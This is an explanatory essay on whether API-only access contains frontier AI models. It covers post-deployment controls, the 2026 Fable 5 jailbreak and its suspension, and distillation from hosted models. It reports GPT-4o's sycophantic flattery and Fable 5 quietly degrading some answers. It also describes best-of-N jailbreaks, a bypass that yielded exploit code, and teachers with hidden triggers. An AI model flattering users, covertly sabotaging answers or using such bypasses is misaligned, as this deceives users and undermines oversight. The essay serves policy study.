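# API-only access as a containment condition for frontier AI models

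## What does it mean to offer an AI model only through an API?

API-only access means that the developer of an AI model keeps the model on servers it owns or rents, and lets outsiders use it by sending requests over the internet. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format in which one program sends a request to another and gets a reply. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI sell their strongest models this way. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models as files that anyone can download. Regulators and commentators have proposed making API-only access a legal condition for deploying frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), arguing that it contains them. Whether it does depends on what leaves the server and what people want to contain.

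### Weights and requests

A language model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers the calculation uses. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file, ordinary software and enough computing power can run the model and do whatever the original can do.

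Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because Moonshot sold access to it before publishing it. The programmer Willison tried the model on 23 October 2026, when it was available only through Moonshot's API (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Willison's request consisted of the address of Moonshot's server, a secret key tied to an account, the model's name, a few settings and an instruction to draw a pelican riding a bicycle.

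On the server, software looks up the key and rejects the request if the account has no credit or no permission to use that model. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them to the model as numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The user receives the answer but never receives the weights.

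The developer usually charges by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received. Customers may learn very little about the model they are paying for. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the earlier Claude Fable 5's number of weights, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

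Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after Willison's test. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes commands that start the model on the user's server. The server accepts requests in much the same format as before, but they now go to the user's machine, so Moonshot does not see them and cannot refuse them.

Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for a Chinese technology site, puts the file containing the model's 2.8 trillion weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced a specialised chip with 141 gigabytes of memory at roughly $32,000, so the ten or so chips needed just to hold the compressed file would cost about $320,000. Companies and universities can afford that, and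 others can rent the hardware by the hour. The paper therefore distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which also takes money, equipment and skill.

### Changing, copying and guarding a model

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a comparatively small dataset. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can do it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the altered version and keeps it on its own servers.

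Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, until the student behaves similarly. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

A safeguard is any measure against harmful use, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or checking who holds an account. A classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block or reroute them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent questions on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the rerouted questions were harmless. Anthropic offered the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to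 a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

Much of what makes Fable safe to sell widely runs on the server, separately from the model's weights. Someone who downloaded the weights could run them without the classifiers. OpenAI (2024) told the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in a comment that a malicious user who has the weights can often remove the safeguards.

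### Structured access

OpenAI sold access through an API before anyone had developed a theory of the practice. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first, while it watched for misuse. A year later, it kept the weights of the much stronger GPT-3 private and gave approved customers access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would pay for research, and the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run themselves. The third reason was safety, because OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models and an API would let it change the terms of access later. Both the commercial and safety motives favoured an API, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the decision.

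Shevlane (2022) named the practice and set out its theory in *Structured access*. The argument begins with a dilemma, which *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, also by Shevlane, describes more briefly. A developer that publishes a model lets researchers study it and businesses build on it, but typically cannot find out what people do with it or stop them. Withholding the model avoids this, but outsiders cannot look for its faults, and its benefits go to waste.

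Until then, AI researchers had mostly argued about how much information to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which its owner can let people use without handing it over. For this to work, the developer has to restrict what users do and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering the system. Both are easier when the model runs in the developer's data centre than on the user's computer.

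Shevlane also considers time. According to the "Collingridge dilemma", a general theory about technology, once an invention's effects are clear, nobody can undo them. This clearly applies to published model weights, since no one can recall every copy, but a developer that has kept the weights can still restrict the service or shut it down.

Shevlane acknowledged some of the argument's weak points. Researchers who can only send and receive text learn less than those who can examine the model's internals, but exposing more of the internals makes the model easier to steal. As a partial remedy, Shevlane proposed remote analysis, in which researchers submit code and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. Even a basic API can reveal information that the developer hasn't disclosed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that outsiders used OpenAI's API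 to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models it sold, which OpenAI had not specified.

OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to allow. Shevlane suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party, and expected that governments might eventually prohibit some uses.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models), argued that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a six-level scale. The table's examples from 2022 and earlier are Solaiman's.

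| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no news that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher (as of 2022) |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time, in planned steps | GPT-2 (2019); Kimi K3.1 Pro (October to November 2026) |
| Hosted | A website or app in which to type requests | The image generator Midjourney (2022) |
| API | Requests from the user's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (2020); Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (2026) |
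| Downloadable | The weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro (since 4 November 2026) |
| Fully open | The weights, the training data and the code | BLOOM (2022); Olmo 3 (2025) |

Olmo 3 comes from the American research institute Ai2. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the Olmo family, reserves the term "open source" for models like it. Kimi is an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, but under Moonshot's own licence.

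At most levels, the developer also decides who gets access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model offered through the same kind of interface, but anyone can buy access to Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted researchers and partners.

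A model's place on the scale reflects its openness and is a poor guide to its ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the open-weight lag, the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the benchmark score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. Raschka notes that the true lag may be longer because companies may have had private models at that level sooner.

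Developers also can't always keep a model's weights private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

### What there is to contain

People who say that an API "contains" a model may mean that it prevents anyone outside the developer's control from getting the weights. They may mean that it prevents anyone else from ending up with a model that can do the same things. Or they may mean that it limits harmful uses, whoever runs the model.

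Offering a model only through an API can keep its file from being copied, but customers can still reproduce some of its abilities or use it to cause harm. Suppose a company hosts a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and nobody ever copies the file. One customer could send several hundred thousand requests and use the answers to train a smaller model that finds many of the same flaws. Another could open an account under a false name and use the answers to break into a hospital's network.

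OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that several state-linked hacking groups had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through its hosted service to help with their operations. OpenAI and Microsoft detected the groups and disrupted their work. OpenAI added that it could not have done this if the weights had been public, because the hackers would have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells API access, so it has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound because a developer cannot monitor or cut off a user who never contacts its servers.

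Harmful use can also stay low after a model's weights become public. OpenAI published the smaller versions of GPT-2, saw no significant misuse and went on to publish the largest. Misuse most likely stayed low because GPT-2 could not do much damage, which is not a safe assumption for frontier models in 2026.

### The condition and its leaks

The rule under examination is a non-release mandate, under which an authority allows a developer to deploy a model on condition that the developer does not release the weights. The legal meaning of "release" is disputed. The mandate includes only part of Shevlane's idea of structured access, which also covers rules on use and the means to enforce them. Because a bare non-release mandate restricts only what happens to the weights, a developer could comply while selling unfiltered, unmonitored access to anyone with a bank card.

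The mandate allows API access but not downloadable weights, which are separate levels on Solaiman's scale. This containment can fail in four ways. Customers can train their own model on the hosted model's answers. People whom the developer would not admit can get in with stolen keys, shared accounts or access bought from a reseller. Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can train away its refusals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An intruder or an employee can copy the weights themselves, which specialists call exfiltration.

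## What can a developer still do after deployment if it keeps the weights?

A developer that hosts its model receives every request, and after launch it can still keep records, turn customers away, change the model's responses or switch the model off. The table lists the main controls, roughly from mildest to most drastic, and what happens to each once someone has downloaded the weights.

| Control | What the developer does | How soon it works | With a downloaded copy |
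|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keeps requests and answers for analysis | At once, though a pattern may take days to show | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limit | Caps how much an account can send in a given time | At once | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
| Account ban | Cancels a customer's key | At the next request | There is no key to cancel |
| Rerouting | Passes risky requests to a weaker model | At once, if a classifier flags the request | The user can leave the classifier out |
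| New classifier | Trains and installs a better filter | Days or weeks | The user can decline to install it |
| Rollback | Puts an earlier version back | About a day | The user keeps whichever version they prefer |
| Withdrawal | Stops running the model for customers | Hours | The copy keeps working |

The last column describes people who run the weights on machines they own or rent. People can also buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can log requests, limit use and ban users much as the original developer would, but someone who intends harm can avoid hosts that take these measures.

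### Keeping records and limiting accounts

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Each request may look like an oddly worded question unless it is seen alongside the others from the same account. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that look harmless one at a time.

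Since June 2026, Anthropic has required records of conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers whose contracts had previously let them leave no records. Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after the software has flagged it, and they cannot alter the log of what they have opened. The system deletes the records after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them.

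Some banks, hospitals and law firms found the policy hard to accept because they have strict rules about who may see their data. In September 2026, Anthropic offered them a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still searches the records for suspicious patterns, but it sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. A month earlier, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without keeping prompts.

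The compromise works well if a thief has stolen a bank's API key, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. It works less well if the person misusing the model is an employee of the customer, especially one on the team that reviews the warnings. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing which customers are eligible. The 30-day rule still applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 unless Anthropic authorises an exception, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

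Rate limits need no investigation, because the server applies them automatically to everyone. They are more effective against bulk use than against a patient attacker. Under a cap of ten requests a minute, for instance, an attacker could still try 300 versions of a forbidden request in half an hour.

A developer can ban one customer's account without affecting the others. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it was sharing an early version of Mythos with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a cyberdefence programme. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did. *The Washington Post* had reported that officials suspected a South Korean firm in the programme of ties to China. Other news accounts named SK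 Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic could act quickly because it knew who the customer was. A ban is much less effective against people who can open another account or hide behind a proxy.

### Changing the answers

A developer can retrain and replace a classifier without changing the main model's weights. It is hard to decide how strict the classifier should be. Requests about software security range from plainly innocent (fixing a crash) to ambiguous (looking for flaws in a program) to plainly dangerous (building a chain of attacks). If the classifier blocks only the plainly dangerous ones, some disguised dangerous requests will get through.

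Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as those that are dangerous. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier then only gets answers to requests in the margin, and an attacker needs a much better one to get answers to dangerous requests. The margin also blocks some requests from honest users, but rerouting to Opus 4.8 reduces the inconvenience because they still get an answer.

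Hosting also makes it practical for a developer to start with strict safeguards and relax them later, whereas a developer that publishes weights has to get the safeguards right before release. When Fable 5 came out, Penn, speaking for Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first and that the company was working on improvements to install after launch.

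### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

OpenAI used two other controls in April 2025, without any government order, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

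The fault came from training. OpenAI adjusts its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the update.

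OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model along with the user's message. Such a change takes effect quickly because it requires no training, and OpenAI says this one removed much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The repair was complete about four days after the update had reached everyone.

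The Marketing AI Institute quoted Roetzer at the time as saying that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model in this way. The developer could not have, but users of a downloaded model receive an update only if they install it, and anyone who disliked the new version could have gone back to the old file. ChatGPT's users had no say in the bad update or its removal.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

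Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before, the company had doubled its safeguards staff. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it try to break the safeguards over thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected.

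Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June, on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent Jassy to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

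At 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to do so. The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placing both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed government permission before giving access to anyone abroad or any foreign national inside the United States, including its own employees.

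American users lost access too, although the order did not mention them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Both models were offline worldwide by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models kept running.

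A developer that keeps the weights can quickly withdraw a model, but it can single out a group of users only if it can identify them. Anthropic had its customers' payment details and usage records, but neither proves citizenship, so the government's attempt to exclude foreigners ended up shutting out everyone.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, and the two sides took another ten days to reach a partial agreement. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". He did not mention easing the restrictions on Fable 5 in his letter, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. It makes sense that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, because the government could check a list of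 about a hundred American companies and agencies, whereas Fable's safeguards had to hold against anyone who signed up.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Users receive a notice when this happens.

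Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their opinion fully, it is awkward for the government's case, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order while the old safeguards were in place.

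The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. The order had lasted 18 days, but that time included negotiations as well as technical work, so 18 days is only an upper limit on how long the patch took.

### Was the order justified?

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a post in which David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration on AI, gave the government's side. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had campaigned for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon and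 then prioritised keeping its consumer product online over safety.

Another official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that Anthropic had lost the government's trust by failing to take the problem seriously. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI safeguards. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained only a demand to take Fable 5 down, with no details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

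Anthropic argued that the finding was too minor to justify a recall. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no company could launch a new one, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a law with a fair and open procedure based on technical facts.

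Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and the model had answered as it should.

The evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous this particular bypass was. Much of that evidence comes from the company, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report. But none of the officials in these news reports described anything the bypass produced that a weaker model could not have.

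The government has a better case if judged on what it knew that Friday. Anthropic had said for months that the abilities behind Fable's safeguards were too dangerous for the public. Officials then learned that someone had got past those safeguards within two days, and they could not know overnight whether the same approach would reach further. A hosted model can be restored after a pause, so pausing it on incomplete evidence does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running. This argument supports taking the model offline for a few days while experts check the report. It gives weaker support for 18 days offline, or for an order issued, according to Anthropic, in a letter that left out the specific concern.

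### What a patch is worth

To illustrate how much difference a patch can make, suppose attackers make 200 harmful attempts a day on a hosted model and 30% succeed, or 60 a day. After three days and 180 successes, the developer installs a classifier that blocks 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, which leaves 0.6 successes a day. If the same attackers use a downloaded copy with the same weakness, they continue at 60 a day because nobody can patch it. After 30 days, the totals are about 196 successes for the hosted model and 1,800 for the copy.

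The result depends heavily on how soon the patch arrives. If it takes 18 days, the hosted model's total rises to about 1,087. If the developer instead withdraws the model on day 3 and restores it with the patch on day 18, the total is about 187, but every honest customer loses access for 15 days.

The example also assumes that attackers keep trying a method that no longer works. If half of them find another that works just as well, they get about 30 successes a day until the developer notices and patches that one too. Anthropic's 99% figure has the same limitation, since it applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. If attackers can download a different model that is equally useful to them, patching the hosted one may only make them switch.

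### Faults that nobody notices

A developer can patch only what it knows about. OpenAI learned how sycophantic its update was from the public's use of it, and Anthropic learned of the bypass from Amazon. An attacker who found the same bypass would have had reason to keep it secret. The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used it. Nolan noted that Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had not raised it with the company.

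When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it announced several measures to find faults sooner. It opened a programme for security researchers to submit jailbreaks, and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before launch.

Anthropic also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion. If they had agreed on a scale by June, the company and the government could have argued about a score rather than whether Anthropic was being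 serious.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

Switching a model off stops new answers, but users keep the ones they already have. Fable 5 was open to the public for about three days before the order. Anyone who had used it in that time to find a flaw in a company's software still had the answer on 13 June, along with any attack code. The developer may be able to use its logs to find out what the model revealed and warn the likely victims. Someone may also use the answers to train another model, which the developer cannot switch off.

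### Losing a tool overnight

Much of the disruption from withdrawing a model falls on honest customers. Companies had already connected Fable 5 to their software, some of it set up to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every tool that might call either model, including through an outside supplier. Switching to Opus 4.8 would keep the tools running, but some companies first had to check whether their contracts, data rules or industry regulations allowed it.

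The cyberdefense partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems also lost access to it for two weeks, because of a flaw in the safeguards of a different product.

Abroad, the episode became an argument against relying on American models at all. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. The order would not have affected a hospital running a downloaded model on its own servers, so for such a user, the developer's inability to withdraw the model is a good reason to choose it.

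### Who else can use the switch

Anyone who can give the developer orders can have a model switched off. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months before June. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied that the export order had anything to do with this conflict. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or came from extreme concern for national security.

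Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the order was meant to protect the public or punish a critic, and that uncertainty is itself a problem. The government gave no detailed public reasons, and it relied on export powers that, according to one legal researcher whom Herrera and Nolan interviewed, were never designed for this purpose. Whatever the motive, other companies took notice. Two weeks later, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, listed another shutdown among the risks to Anthropic's plan to go public.

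A company can also misuse its control in ways that are harder to see. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at launch gave degraded answers to some requests about building cutting-edge AI. Users could not see when it did this. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* recounts that after developers complained, Anthropic said it had made the wrong tradeoff and moved towards openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have done this for safety, but a company that wanted to hold back its competitors could use the same method. Customers who see only the answers would struggle to tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary mistake.

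Shutting off access too readily could also make faults harder to find. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon had told both Anthropic and the White House what its researchers had found, and a day later the product was no longer available. The next company to find a bypass may tell only the developer, and a developer that finds one itself may not disclose it.

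## Can a model's abilities be copied from its answers?

Anyone who saves a hosted model's answers can use them to train another model, a process called distillation. The hosted model is the teacher, and the student is usually an open-weight model that already writes fluently and has considerable knowledge. How much the student improves depends on its initial ability and on how much of the teacher's reasoning the answers include.

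### From prompts to a student

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues set out to teach an ordinary model to work through hard problems at length, as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did. They published the data and code for this small distillation.

The team first collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics. It sent each one to Gemini through Google's API and saved the answer and the reasoning trace, which is the working a model writes out before it answers.

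The team then removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581. It also removed every question that either of two open-weight Qwen models could already solve, because a student model learns little from those, and 24,496 remained. From these it drew most of a final set of 1,000 questions in 50 subjects, favouring long reasoning traces. It kept wrong answers because it cared more about the way of working than about the results, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final set correct.

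The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. At each step of training, the student received a question and the beginning of Gemini's text and predicted the next token. The training program compared the prediction with the token Gemini wrote and adjusted the student's weights to make Gemini's token more likely. It did this for every token in every trace. The run took 26 minutes on 16 specialised chips.

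### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose that at some point in an answer only three tokens could come next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the trainer can see the teacher's probabilities (p), the usual measure of how far the student's (q) are from them is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p/q)

= 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2)

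= 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, so the aim of training is to lower it at every position in the text. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens or more, and *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) compares only the teacher's few most probable tokens and lumps the rest together. This shortcut loses little information. In the example, keeping the top token and lumping the other two together gives 0.082 nats instead of 0.085.

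Customers of closed models rarely see these probabilities. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers once returned them but have since restricted them. As a result, distillation from an API now generally means training on text, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

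With text alone, the loss at each position is −ln q for the token the teacher chose. That is 0.693 for the first token, 1.204 for the second and 1.609 for the third. Weighted by how often the teacher chooses each, the average is 0.887. Of this, 0.802 measures the teacher's own randomness, which the student cannot change, and the remaining 0.085 is the same KL divergence as before. Lowering the average loss on the teacher's text therefore lowers the KL divergence.

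Sampled text gives a student model only a noisy estimate of the original model's probabilities. If the original model gives a particular first token a 70% probability, that token's share of ten samples is typically off by about 14 percentage points, and its share of a thousand samples by about 1.4. No student sees the same position a thousand times, but it uses the same weights for all its predictions, so what it learns from similar positions adds up.

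Probabilities can still carry information that text mostly leaves out. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers with a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students trained on text picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on probabilities picked up substantially more.

A teacher can also grade the student's own answers against a list of criteria. Training on such scores, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a form of reinforcement learning. It corrects mistakes the student actually makes, which may never appear in the teacher's own text, and it can be useful for tasks with no answer key. However, it requires a call to the teacher for every attempt. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert calls graders in reinforcement learning messy and considers a model as expensive as Claude Fable unaffordable in that role.

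### Style before ability

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online.

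Crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers with those of "student" models trained on its output, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the training lowered the 13-billion-parameter student's score from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The students had mostly learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did the same 13% of the time before the training and 81% after it. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, and the crowd workers apparently mistook this confidence for accuracy.

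Gudibande and colleagues also tried copying one narrow skill. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers and trained the same model on those alone. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that a model trained this way improves on what the training text covers, and that a stronger starting model helps much more than extra ChatGPT text.

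### What reasoning traces changed

By 2025, student models were stronger before training, and some teacher models wrote out their reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues tested their student model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. It solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards. When they also made it keep working whenever it would have stopped early, it solved 17, one fewer than Gemini. Training raised its score less on doctoral-level science questions, which demand more knowledge, from 49.0% to 56.6%.

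The choice of examples mattered more than the number. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement over training on the selected 1,000, while training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave much worse results. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* likewise reports a notable improvement in reasoning from fewer than 920 examples.

More data can still improve a student model further. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 training samples for smaller models. A student with 32 billion weights trained on them scored 72.6% on the same competition, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its full reasoning, so the result shows what is possible under good conditions.

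For small models, copying another model's answers can also work better than reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons between distilled models and similar ones trained by reinforcement learning alone. In DeepSeek's comparison, the distilled model averaged 71.55 across several tests and the reinforcement-learning model 58.45. In one by the French company Mistral, the gap was much smaller, at 60.71 to 58.91. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason. It counted a problem as solved if any of a model's many attempts succeeded. On that measure, reinforcement learning did not take models beyond what their starting models could already do, but distillation from R1 did.

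These teachers showed their full reasoning, which Google and others have since hidden. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student model can still learn from newer commercial models' answers. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that initially solved under 1% of the school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test. Training it on questions with final answers alone raised this to 3.4%. Training it on worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini raised it to between 52% and 55%. Worked solutions helped this small student much less on harder competition problems, where it scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone.

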